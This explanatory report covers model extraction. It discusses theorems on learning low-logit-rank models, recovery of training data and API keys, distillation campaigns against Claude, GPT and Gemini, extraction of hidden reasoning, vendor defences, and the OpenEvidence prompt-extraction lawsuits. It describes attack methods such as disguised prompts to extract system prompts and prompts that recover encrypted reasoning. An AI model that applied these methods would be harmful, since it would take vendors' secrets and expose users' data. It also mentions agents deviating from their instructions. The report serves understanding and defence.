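next token zₜ ~ softmax(Bₜ xₜ₋₁), then xₜ = A(zₜ, t) xₜ₋₁

Here A(zₜ, t) is a matrix that depends on the latest token and its position. An attacker can provably learn such a program using a number of queries and an amount of computing time that grow only polynomially with d, the vocabulary size, the text length and the required accuracy.

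Real models have only approximately low rank. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025), by the same researchers, extended the theorem to models that are close enough to low rank. The attacker gets a program that produces each possible text with nearly the same probability as the target, but the program does not reveal the target's weights.

The theorem assumes that the approximation error falls with rank d as about 1/d^C for some large constant C, but on the one-billion-parameter model tested, it fell as roughly 1/d^0.1. At that rate, halving the error requires a rank 1,024 times as high. The attacker also needs the logits for the whole vocabulary after any text they choose, which commercial APIs generally don't provide.

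The researchers tried a simplified version of the algorithm on a model with eight million parameters that writes children's stories. The copy, which had a rank of 4,000, produced readable sentences that didn't always make sense, such as one in which an upset bear "still soundly looked down the newspaper".

Liu and Moitra proved earlier, in *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024), that an attacker can efficiently learn any model whose probabilities, rather than its logits, form a low-rank table. The attacker needs only text, choosing the beginning and receiving random continuations. The result covers hidden Markov models, which early language software used. Low-rank probabilities are a less realistic assumption for modern models, whose logits have much more structure than their probabilities.

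### Why it matters who chooses the prompts

In all these theorems, the attacker can choose the prompts, and a problem called noisy parity shows why. Suppose a model writes 100 random bits, followed by a final bit that indicates whether the number of 1s in certain secret positions is odd. The final bit is wrong one time in ten.

Someone who only reads the model's output would find it very hard to identify the secret positions. They could do so by solving equations if there were no errors, but the errors make every known method infeasible as the number of bits grows, and cryptographers generally believe that no efficient method exists. An attacker who can choose the first 100 bits can find the positions easily. They submit a string with a 1 in the first position and 0s in the other 99, and ask for the final bit several times. If it is usually 1, the first position is in the secret set. They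 then repeat this for each of the other positions.

Golowich and colleagues showed that a model with a logit rank of only 2 can encode the noisy parity problem. If that problem is as hard as cryptographers think, no efficient method can learn every low-rank model from its ordinary output. This is a worst-case result, and natural language is apparently easier, since developers train useful models on text generated by other models.

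### Fragments of the training data

Some training data leaks because models memorise it, especially passages that appear many times. *Practical Secrets Extraction Against Black-Box LLMs* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 study that extracted word-for-word passages from GPT-2. It also cites a study by Nasr and colleagues, presented in 2025, that extracted training data from production chatbots using only their output.

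Zhao and colleagues looked for API keys, the passwords that programs use to access paid services. Developers sometimes publish them by mistake in code that later becomes training data. In a controlled test, the researchers trained three open models on code containing 100 keys for each of five services. Their method recovered an average of 35 to 49 keys per service, depending on the model, while simpler methods recovered 28 to 44. Results for individual services ranged from 5 keys to 65. The models also produced many fake keys, and in one set of tests only 2% to 24% of the plausible candidates were real.

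These rates probably don't apply to commercial models, because the researchers had just trained their models on the keys they were looking for. They also tested three deployed models, Qwen3-27B, GPT-Codex 5.3 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and show six keys that these produced, each with a public match on GitHub. For ethical reasons, the researchers didn't check whether the keys still worked. The matches suggest that the models had memorised real keys, but they aren't evidence that private data leaked, because the keys were already public. The paper doesn't give a success rate for these models.

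### The full dataset and the training recipe

Queries cannot recover a whole dataset if the model is too small to store it. In its public summary of GPT-6 Astra's training content, OpenAI ticked the range "more than 10 trillion tokens". At about four characters per token, ten trillion tokens is 40 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the highest storage rate that Li cites, a model with a trillion parameters could hold 0.45 terabytes. Even if the text were compressed to a tenth of its size, the model could hold only about a ninth of it, and it also has to store everything else it has learned.

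No query can recover the documents that a vendor filtered out before training, because their contents had no effect on the model. An attacker might guess some of the filter's rules from gaps in the model's answers, but couldn't easily tell whether the vendor had removed the missing text or never collected it.

There also seems to be no published attack that recovers a full training recipe from a model's answers, though the settings a vendor used may leave traces. When IBM searched for good training settings, it paid partly to learn which ones didn't work, and those failures left no trace in the final model.

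### Limits by type of secret

| Secret | Best recovery shown | Access needed | Kind of limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Exact text, from many applications | Text only | Practical: depends on the defences |
| Last layer | All but an unknown d × d matrix, for two older OpenAI models | Logprobs and logit bias | Exact weights proved impossible |
| Total number of parameters | Usually within a factor of three | Text only | No exact method known |
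| Weights of a small ReLU network | Nearly all of about 14,000, up to symmetries | Labels for any real-valued input, and a known architecture | Cost rises with depth, sometimes exponentially |
| Inner layers of a language model | Single blocks, outside the full model | Direct access to the block | Not done through an API |
| An attention head's separate W_Q and W_K | Their product, for one layer | Exact outputs for any real-valued input | Proved impossible |
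| Output probabilities for any text | A rough copy of a very small model | Full logits for chosen prompts | Believed infeasible in the worst case without chosen prompts |
| Individual training passages | Text and API keys from deployed models | Text only | Only what the model memorised |
| Full training set | Fragments | Text only | Probably too large for the model to store |
| Documents removed before training | None | No access is enough | Impossible in principle |
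| Training recipe | No full recipe | Unknown | Not done, and failed experiments leave no trace |

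## Copying a model's abilities by training on its answers

A company that wants a model as good at coding as Claude can train its own model on Claude's answers, without needing Claude's weights or Anthropic's training recipe. Training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher) is called distillation, a standard technique that vendors use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. It becomes a form of extraction when a company does it to a rival's model without permission. Vendors' terms often forbid this, though it is less clear whether the law does.

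A rival that distilled a closed model would get some of the benefit of work the vendor paid for, such as the search for good training settings, without learning the settings themselves. It would still need its own base model and chips. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, notes in an issue brief that a student model's abilities depend partly on how many outputs its makers can collect and how much computing power they have for training.

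### From answers to training data

A distiller starts with prompts that exercise the ability it wants, such as a large set of programming problems. It sends them to the teacher, stores the replies and throws out the bad ones. With code, it can do this automatically by running each program. It then trains the student to predict every token of the teacher's reply r to a query Q, by minimising

L = − Σₜ log q(rₜ | Q, r₁, … , rₜ₋₁)

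Here q is the probability that the student gives to the token the teacher actually wrote.

Text alone is enough for this. Suppose the teacher gives three possible next tokens probabilities p of 67%, 24% and 9%. The student sees only the token that the teacher happened to draw, but over many draws its average loss is

− Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ

The loss is about 1.10 if the student gives each token a probability of one third. It is lowest, about 0.83, when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Distillation therefore still works if the vendor withdraws logprobs, but it is less efficient because the student needs many sampled tokens to learn what one list of probabilities would have shown.

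A model's answers cost little compared with the research that produced the model. At the prices listed for Claude Fable 5, an exchange with 1,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens costs 11 cents, so a million such exchanges would cost $110,000.

### A controlled experiment with embedding models

Tamber, Xian and Lin (2025), in *Can't Hide Behind the API*, copied commercial embedding models from OpenAI and Cohere. Such models convert texts with similar meanings into similar vectors, so a search engine can find relevant documents by comparing a question's vector with the documents' vectors. The researchers sent texts to the two companies' APIs and trained their own models on the texts and the returned vectors.

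The copies were about as good as the originals at finding relevant documents, and they cost less than $300. Tamber and colleagues also trained a single student on several teachers at once. Some students produced shorter vectors than the teachers and were presumably smaller models, but still gave competitive search results.

This is cleaner evidence than any report of a real campaign, because the researchers knew what data the student had learned from, what it cost and how well the student did afterwards. But the $300 figure doesn't show what copying a chatbot would cost, because an embedding model has one narrow job and its replies are unusually informative. If its vectors have 1,536 entries, every reply gives the student 1,536 exact numbers to match, while a chatbot's reply gives it one randomly drawn token at a time. The study also measured what Jagielski and colleagues call task accuracy,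 which a student can match by finding relevant documents as often as its teacher does, even if the two fail on different searches.

### Why reasoning and grades teach more than answers

A student model trained on the question "What is 17 × 24?" and the answer "408" can reduce its loss by memorising the answer, which won't help with 18 × 24. If the teacher's reply also includes its working (17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, 340 + 68 = 408), the student practises splitting a number, multiplying the parts and adding the results, all of which it can use in other problems. The difference matters more in long tasks. A finished bug fix reveals little about which files the teacher read, which explanations it tried first and how it ruled them out, but a reasoning trace may record all of this.

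Anthropic measured the effect on SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on fixing real software bugs. A student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4%, and one trained on summaries of that reasoning scored 71.8%, according to 许's Chinese news report *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*. The second student therefore failed about 44% more often.

The report doesn't give the student's score before distillation, so it is hard to tell how much protection the summaries provided. Training on the summaries would have produced more than half of the possible gain if the student started at 60%, but about a sixth if it started at 70%.

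OpenAI found a difference in the same direction, according to *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026). When it trained student models on coding and defensive security work, those that learned from exact reasoning traces did better than those that learned from high-level summaries. The gap remained after a light round of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task, gets a score and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well.

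A distiller can also use the teacher to produce these scores. Suppose the student writes four essays on one topic and the teacher grades them 9, 5, 3 and 3 out of 10. The average is 5, so training makes the first essay more likely and the last two less likely, and leaves the second roughly alone. This lets the student learn from its own mistakes, which the teacher's answers can't correct directly because the teacher may never make them. The teacher's grades are less useful where a computer can check the result, as with code that has to pass a test, and more useful for writing or open-ended research, where the distiller would otherwise have to pay human experts.

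### Campaigns that vendors have reported

US vendors began publishing figures in February 2026. Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against Gemini. OpenAI told a US House committee that employees of the Chinese company DeepSeek had written code to collect outputs from American models for distillation, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*.

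Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) was the most detailed account. It accused three Chinese companies of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. All three sought help with reasoning, coding or tool use, and DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning.

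A vendor can see the prompts it receives, when they arrive, how accounts pay and which network addresses they use. Anthropic relied on such evidence to name the companies. It traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign while the campaign was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

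In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described further campaigns by seven Chinese companies and gave totals for five of them. The table's daily averages are each campaign's total divided by its length in days, which is assumed to be the whole three months for Alibaba and Moonshot.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
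| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The total is about 190 million exchanges, roughly 12 times the February figure. Alibaba accounts for four-fifths of it. The other two companies were MiniMax and SenseTime, which had bought records of other people's conversations with Claude.

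Some exchanges had uses other than giving a student model new examples to learn from. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. Moonshot passed some of its customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers Claude's replies as if they came from its Kimi model, almost 300,000 times in one ten-day period. Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training, but it was also using Claude to run its product.

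Anthropic says DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi fed their own users' conversations into Claude. Real conversations make good prompts because they show what people ask for. These conversations also contained names, email addresses, company documents and working passwords, which the users had never agreed to send to Anthropic.

Vendors can rarely see how their models' answers are used. Anthropic could see more with SenseTime, because SenseTime had used Claude to write its distillation software and to start and monitor its training runs. Anthropic also says that Alibaba collected transcripts and used them to train versions 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 of its Qwen models.

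OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published at the end of September, describes an attempt to extract the hidden reasoning of its models that began in the first week of July. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI saw 16,000 matching prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. By 28 July, when OpenAI stopped the campaign, it had counted 15,000 suspicious users. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot but was unsure whether all the activity was connected.

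### The government advisory and its dates

In a joint advisory on distillation published in September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models from late 2024 onwards. The advisory says the Chinese government probably knew. The White House had already made a similar charge in a memorandum, which ASIS International's *Distillation AI Systems* quotes. Anthropic's September report names all of these companies except StepFun, and also names Xiaomi and SenseTime.

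Some of the details in the advisory can't be right as written. According to the advisory, DeepSeek distilled 12 American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train its R1 and V3 models. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) dates its results for GPT-5 to August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out that September. Even Claude 3.7, the oldest Claude model listed, came out a month after the original R1.

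The agencies may also have been counting later versions, since DeepSeek updated both models during 2025, but the end date would still be wrong. The list for Moonshot has other signs of loose editing. It includes both Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and Nano Banana, which are two names for one model. It also includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away under a licence that lets anyone use them, so Moonshot would not have needed to deceive anyone to distil it.

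The advisory also makes an important claim that is missing from Anthropic's report. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that Moonshot extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic describes campaigns against its Opus models and only one distillation attempt on Fable, by Zhipu, which gave up because of the model's cybersecurity safeguards. The agencies may have had information that Anthropic left out.

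These problems make the lists of source models unreliable evidence of which American model contributed to which Chinese one, though they don't suggest that the campaigns were invented.

### How far to trust the accusers

Most of the accusers gain from being believed, because the companies they name are competitors, and several of these give away models that customers might otherwise pay for. Anthropic also favours limits on the sale of advanced chips to China, and in its February report it used the campaigns as an argument for them. Government agencies have their own interest in presenting China as a threat, and they may have relied partly on information that the vendors say they share with the authorities.

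Anthropic published more of its evidence than OpenAI did. It gave counts, time periods and the kinds of records it used to identify each company, though outsiders can't check those records. OpenAI published no technical basis for naming Moonshot and told CyberScoop that it was withholding more information for security reasons.

It is still likely that Chinese companies have collected large numbers of answers from American models. Several vendors reported similar activity on separate systems, and some of Anthropic's statements are specific enough that it would be embarrassing for the company if the accused could disprove them. Zheng and colleagues, who have no stake in the dispute, also found that StepFun's Step3 tends to name DeepSeek or OpenAI as its developer. This is weak evidence, because the web is full of text by ChatGPT and a model can learn to do this from that text without deliberate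 distillation.

Just Security also objects that American companies trained their own models on material scraped from the internet, often without permission. This affects whether the companies are entitled to complain, but not whether the campaigns took place.

### How much distillation has helped

It is much harder to say how much the answers improved the Chinese models. The NSA, CISA and FBI infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of the companies' development strategy. But the number of queries, while it shows how much a company wanted the data, is little evidence of what it gained. Measuring the gain would require training the same model with and without the distilled data, which only the accused companies could do for their own models.

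The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. The size of this omission depends on whether they mean the cost to DeepSeek or to the American companies whose models wrote the data. At the price of Claude Fable 5, ten billion tokens of output would cost $500,000, which would add about 9% to DeepSeek's figure. The American companies spent far more on their models, and a distiller avoids almost all of that spending.

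Other analysts are more cautious. Just Security concedes that the gain from a campaign is "difficult to measure from the outside", even though it argues for sanctions on the companies. It cites the Brookings Institution, a think tank, as saying that distillation may partly explain how Chinese companies get close to American ones with far less computing power. CNAS (2026), another think tank, concludes that distillation helps China remain a "faster follower". *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an article in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, calls the benefits "very jagged", with large gains in some abilities, particularly where a company has no training pipeline of its own.

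These uneven results fit what is known about distillation. A student model can learn quickly from a teacher's answers in a field where its makers lack data, but the answers become less useful once the student is nearly as good as the teacher. Chinese models were about seven months behind American ones on average between 2023 and early 2026, according to Just Security. Distillation would produce such a lag, because a company can't train on a model's answers until that model exists, but so would the Chinese companies doing their own research with fewer chips.

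Volume is also a poor guide because, in Anthropic's own experiments, students improved significantly with fewer exchanges than the campaigns had collected. Anthropic also found that a student could gain dangerous abilities in biology or cybersecurity even when the exchanges contained little about either subject, because better reasoning helps across subjects. The teacher's safeguards don't carry over in the same way. This is the main safety argument against distillation, separate from the commercial one.

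### Hiding the reasoning

Vendors can't hide a model's answers, because customers pay for them, but they can hide its reasoning. OpenAI and Anthropic return a summary of the reasoning, or nothing, and keep the full text encrypted so that the model can use it later in the conversation. Anyone copying the model has to train on the answers and summaries, unless they can get it to reveal its full reasoning.

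OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, describes a defense that combines model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement. O'Shei reports that attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier in a conversation succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. The improvement is large, but OpenAI ran the test itself. If it used only kinds of attack it already knew about, a new kind might succeed more often than that.

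Anthropic has added restrictions on what customers can do with the encrypted reasoning. On its newest models, API accounts created after 31 August 2026 can't edit anything that comes before the reasoning in a conversation. According to 许, older Claude models can't read reasoning written by newer ones, and reasoning from Claude Sonnet 5.5 works only for the organisation that requested it.

### Detecting distillers and checking accounts

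A single distillation prompt usually looks harmless. It might ask for a careful analysis of some data, as real analysts often do. Anthropic therefore looks for huge numbers of similar prompts from coordinated accounts, all aimed at one valuable ability. Like AdvGuard, the defence against prompt extraction that links similar queries, this approach is weaker against a few well-chosen requests than against a long campaign.

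Anthropic's newer classifiers also check individual requests and block attempts to extract reasoning. 许 reports that they block fewer than one in 1,000 legitimate requests. A developer who sends 100,000 requests a month could therefore lose up to 100. A blocked request would be a minor nuisance in a chat but could interrupt an agent halfway through a long job.

Vendors can then act against the accounts. Anthropic has banned tens of thousands, some less than two hours after they started an attack. It may require people to prove their identity if it suspects they are reselling Claude or using it from a country it doesn't serve. Bans alone have not been enough. When Anthropic banned one group of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. Anthropic therefore tries to work out which company is behind a group of accounts, so it can remove them all together.

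### Making the answers less useful

The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that vendors "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers to make the data less useful. Researchers have developed several ways to do this. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Hartman, Javaraman and colleagues (2026) study *antidistillation*, in which the vendor changes reasoning traces so that a student model learns less from them. They also consider how easily a distiller could detect the changes, because a distiller that notices poisoned examples can leave them out of its training data.

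Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, rewrite the teacher's traces either to make students perform worse without making the teacher worse, or to add a watermark, a pattern that a student picks up in training and that the vendor can later test for in a suspected copy. A watermark would give a vendor better evidence than account records to show a court or a sceptical public, though it doesn't prevent distillation.

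Silently altered answers are risky for honest customers, who may rely on a worse answer without knowing it. A customer whose request is blocked by mistake at least knows and can complain or go elsewhere. Anthropic has kept its measures against distillation visible to users, but in June 2026 it announced hidden ones for a related purpose. Willison (2026) quotes the company's explanation that Claude Fable 5 would be less effective at some kinds of AI development and that users would not be told. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Willison thought it was the first time the company had announced silent interventions of this kind.

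### Anthropic's 90 to 99% reduction

In October 2026, Anthropic announced that its new defences were working. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that distillers were harvesting around 90 to 99% less reasoning data. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes the company as saying that the number of reasoning tokens extracted was "10 to 100 times lower".

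Students can still learn from ordinary answers and summaries, so the reduction doesn't mean they became 90 to 99% less capable. The starting point was also very high. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges fell by 90%, 15 million would remain, nearly as many as Anthropic had attributed to all three companies in February. A fall of 99% would leave 1.5 million. Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, so the reduction would look larger than it was if a distiller had learned to avoid detection.

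Some of the distillers may have moved to other models. Anthropic warns that one vendor's defences achieve little if attackers can switch to a less protected model, which it had seen Zhipu do after giving up on Fable. It published its methods partly to persuade other vendors to adopt them.

The defences also cost Anthropic money, because distillers pay for the tokens they use. 许 reports that Anthropic turned away "meaningful" revenue from trillions of tokens. At Claude Fable 5's prices, each trillion would bring in $10 million to $50 million, depending on the mix of input and output, though cheaper models would bring in less. This is some evidence that Anthropic takes the threat seriously, since it could have complained about its rivals while still accepting their money.

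These defences also affect legitimate developers. Some have had to change their software because they can no longer edit earlier parts of a conversation. Accounts that repeatedly trigger the defences get lower usage limits. Since 24 September 2026, Anthropic has also charged for requests that its most accurate safeguards block. This discourages attackers from retrying, but customers can also be charged for requests that were wrongly blocked.

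Hidden reasoning most hurts developers who need to know why an agent acted as it did. McCanna (2026), in *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, found that the records Anthropic's coding agent had saved on his computer contained encrypted reasoning he couldn't read. The readable version was a summary, and getting the full text required an enterprise agreement. He warns developers not to promise anyone an audit trail on this basis. O'Shei makes a similar complaint about OpenAI. Users pay for the reasoning tokens, and although a model's reasoning isn't always a reliable account of what it is doing, it is often the first sign that an agent has stopped following instructions, which a developer who sees only the agent's actions may not notice until it has deleted something.

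## Trade secret law, contracts and computer-misuse law

In the United States, a vendor that can't stop an outsider from extracting information may still be able to sue for trade secret misappropriation, breach of contract or unauthorized computer access. Courts have had few chances to apply these laws to someone who only sent queries. OpenEvidence, the medical search company, brought the best-known cases, and by October 2026 it had dropped or settled all of them.

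### The US and EU tests

The US Defend Trade Secrets Act covers information that its owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep secret. The information must also have economic value because others don't generally know it and can't readily discover it by proper means. To win a lawsuit, the owner must show that someone acquired, used or disclosed the secret improperly. The Act's examples of improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation and breaking a duty of secrecy. The Act expressly excludes reverse engineering from improper means, so a lockmaker can buy a rival's lock and take it apart to learn how it works.

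The EU's Trade Secrets Directive defines a trade secret in almost the same way. It lets people observe, study, take apart or test a product that is available to the public or lawfully in their possession. Its preamble adds that a contract can rule out reverse engineering, so a customer who has accepted terms against extraction may have a weaker defence in Europe.

In the US, the effect of such terms is less clear. The law professor Camilla Hrdy, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* (2025), thinks a company shouldn't get a trade secret just by adding a "no reverse engineering" clause to an AI product it releases to the public. Legislators also wrote both laws before chatbots were common, and a chatbot's customer never possesses the model in the way a lockmaker owns the lock it takes apart.

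### A prompt, a number and an ability

A system prompt comes closest to a conventional trade secret because it is a written document that a company can show to only a few employees and that a competitor could use immediately. But many models disclose their system prompts easily, and the law firm Troutman (2025) asks whether information can still be a trade secret if a model freely provides it.

It is also unclear whether tricking a model counts as improper means. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Bloomberg Law that prompt extraction is "a widely practiced form of AI reverse engineering". Eric Goldman of Santa Clara University pointed to a 1970 case in which DuPont sued over aerial photographs of a construction site. The court found that hiring the photographer might count as improper means. Goldman noted that aerial photography was expensive then, whereas anyone can now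 look at a site on Google Earth. By the same reasoning, a court might be less likely to treat disguised questions to a model as spying once most people know how to ask them.

Someone who reconstructs a prompt from a product's normal answers can argue even more strongly that this is reverse engineering, because they never ask the model to disclose anything.

The hidden dimension is a weaker candidate for trade secret protection. Finlayson and colleagues doubted that knowing it would help a competitor, which makes its economic value hard to prove. In early 2024, a customer could also calculate it cheaply from documented API features, which closely resembles ordinary reverse engineering. Restricting those features also strengthened OpenAI's and Google's argument that outsiders can't readily ascertain the number.

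A model's abilities fit the definition of a trade secret worst, because the vendor sells them. The weights and training methods behind them can be trade secrets, but a distiller doesn't obtain those. The lawyer Bahrad Sokhansanj points out in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (2026) that a distiller usually collects only answers, which anyone with an account can get.

The strongest contrary precedent is *Compulife v. Newman*. Compulife let the public request life insurance quotes from its database, and a competitor used a program to collect millions of them. The appeals court allowed a trade secret claim to proceed, reasoning that taking so many quotes could be improper even though each one was public. A vendor could argue the same about millions of model answers. But a scraper could partly rebuild Compulife's database from its quotes, whereas a language model has no stored table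 of answers for a distiller to copy. Sokhansanj notes that the case also involved alleged copying of software code.

A trade secret claim over stolen hidden reasoning traces would be much stronger than one over answers, because OpenAI and Anthropic encrypt the traces and don't sell them to ordinary customers. In July 2026, Sokhansanj wrote that the case would change if distillers could obtain full private reasoning, but that there was no evidence of this. OpenAI and Anthropic have since described campaigns aimed at that reasoning.

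### Why patents and copyright fit poorly

An inventor has to publish an invention to patent it, so a vendor can't patent something it wants to keep secret. A patent on a training method also wouldn't stop a distiller who reached the same result with a different method. According to Sokhansanj, the leading AI companies haven't claimed that distillation infringes their patents.

Copyright protects the wording of a text but not the facts or ideas in it. A long and original system prompt might qualify. If it did, a competitor who copied it word for word could infringe, but one who wrote new instructions with the same effect probably wouldn't. Copyright doesn't cover a model's hidden dimension, because that is a fact.

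Vendors also can't easily claim copyright in the answers that distillers collect. US law doesn't recognise an AI system as an author, and it protects AI-generated text only if a human contributed enough to it. Sokhansanj thinks changing this would be a mistake, because AI companies would gain control over how people use text that the companies didn't write.

### OpenEvidence's complaint against Pathway

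OpenEvidence makes an AI tool that answers doctors' questions using medical research. In February 2025, it sued Pathway Medical, a Canadian competitor, and Pathway's co-founder Louis Mullie in federal court in Massachusetts. Its *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025) called the company's system prompt one of its "crown jewels" and the product of years of investment.

OpenEvidence gave unlimited access only to people who registered as healthcare providers with a US government-issued identification number. It alleged that Mullie registered in September 2024 with a number belonging to a professional in Florida. In November he allegedly sent dozens of messages designed to extract the prompt, some hidden among questions about drugs. OpenEvidence sent Pathway a letter in December demanding that it stop, and said that Pathway then accessed the service again.

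To show that it had taken reasonable measures to keep the prompt secret, OpenEvidence said that only a handful of employees could see it and that all staff signed confidentiality agreements. The company said it had also trained the model to resist extraction, encrypted its code and banned suspicious accounts. It accepted that companies test each other's products, which it compared to a soft-drink maker tasting a rival's soda, but argued that extracting a prompt was more like sneaking into the factory to get the recipe.

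The complaint was weakest on whether the attack had worked. OpenEvidence admitted that it was unclear how much Pathway had obtained. It alleged that Pathway had got at least part of the prompt, but only "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for claims they can't yet support with direct evidence.

### Pathway's reply

In June 2025, Pathway Medical asked the court to dismiss the case. In its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Pathway described the supposed cyberattack as one 15-minute chat on a public website. It said the chatbot had replied each time, in varying words, that the question was outside its scope, and that OpenEvidence had left these replies out of its complaint.

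If that is true, Pathway had a strong answer to the trade secret claim. The Act requires someone to acquire, use or disclose a secret, and Pathway argued that a failed attempt doesn't count. Failure isn't a complete defence, because a court can order a company to stop a threatened misappropriation, but it would leave little basis for damages. If OpenEvidence instead argued that a few disguised questions had got past its protections, Pathway could say that the protections weren't reasonable or the prompt wasn't secret.

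Pathway also objected that OpenEvidence hadn't shown its prompt to the court, even confidentially, or explained which parts were valuable. It noted that Anthropic publishes system prompts, so a prompt isn't automatically a secret.

OpenEvidence had also sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, which covers people who access a computer without authorisation or go beyond the access they have. Pathway relied on *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, in which an appeals court found that the law probably doesn't apply to information on public websites. Mullie was a licensed doctor in Canada, where doctors don't have the American number, and Pathway said he had registered with his real name and email address. It also said that OpenEvidence's head of engineering had posed as a doctor to register with Pathway.

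But according to OpenEvidence, unregistered users could ask only two questions a week, and their questions went to a model trained on less data. At that rate, two dozen questions would take 12 weeks. Mullie could ask them in 15 minutes because he had an account, so it matters whether he was entitled to one.

Pathway also cited *Facebook v. Power Ventures* for the principle that breaking a website's terms doesn't by itself violate the CFAA. But the court also held Power liable for continuing to access Facebook after receiving a letter telling it to stop, and OpenEvidence accused Pathway of much the same conduct.

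Another claim relied on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which bans bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. Pathway cited a 2024 report in which the US Copyright Office found that this ban doesn't prevent researchers from using adversarial prompts to get around a model's safeguards. The Office was advising on exemptions for research, not deciding a dispute between competitors, but its reasoning would help anyone accused of extracting a prompt.

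### How the OpenEvidence cases ended

OpenEvidence filed two more lawsuits in June 2025, against Veracity Health and Doximity, which runs an online network for doctors.

| Defendant | Filed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Pathway Medical | February 2025 | Dropped in October 2025, with the right to sue again |
| Veracity Health | June 2025 | Settlement announced to the court on 31 October 2025 |
| Doximity | June 2025 | Settled in October 2026 |

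Doximity announced in August 2025 that it had bought Pathway. OpenEvidence then dropped its trade-secrets suit against Pathway, saying it would be more efficient to pursue its claims against both companies together, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025). A few days later, OpenEvidence settled with Veracity Health, which it had accused of breaking OpenEvidence's terms of service to obtain information from its product. The settlement terms weren't immediately available, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025).

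In the remaining case, OpenEvidence accused Doximity's executives and employees of posing as doctors and trying to make the chatbot reveal confidential information. Doximity denied this and countersued for defamation and false advertising. It accused OpenEvidence of trying to "use the courts to stifle fair competition", according to Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Doximity, Inc. et al* (2025).

OpenEvidence added Pathway to this lawsuit on 29 October 2025 but dropped its trade secret claim. Doximity's *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), part of its annual report, lists the claims that replaced it: computer misuse, breach of contract, unjust enrichment and trespass to chattels (interfering with someone's property). None of these required OpenEvidence to prove that its prompt was a secret. The change may also have spared OpenEvidence from describing the prompt in detail to a competitor's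 lawyers.

In January 2026, Judge Richard Stearns dismissed the trespass claim and two of Pathway's counterclaims, and let the rest of the case continue. He found the computer-misuse claim plausible enough to investigate, but he didn't decide whether Doximity or Pathway had broken the law, because a judge at this stage assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true.

OpenEvidence and Doximity settled before trial. They reached an agreement in principle in mid-October 2026 and asked the court to dismiss all claims permanently, according to the Taiwanese news report *醫療 AI 數據竊取疑雲落幕 OpenEvidence、Doximity 訴訟和解* (何, 2026). They were exchanging evidence at the time, and OpenEvidence faced a deadline to hand over internal messages. *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle* (Hughes, 2026) also reports the settlement.

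Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, had already observed that the Pathway case ended with its main issues unanswered. The Doximity settlement means that these cases produced no final decision on any of the following:

- whether a system prompt can be a trade secret if users can get the model to repeat it
- whether training a model to refuse counts as a reasonable measure
- whether a deceptive prompt is an improper means or just reverse engineering
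- whether getting past a model's refusal, from an account the user is entitled to have, can violate the CFAA.

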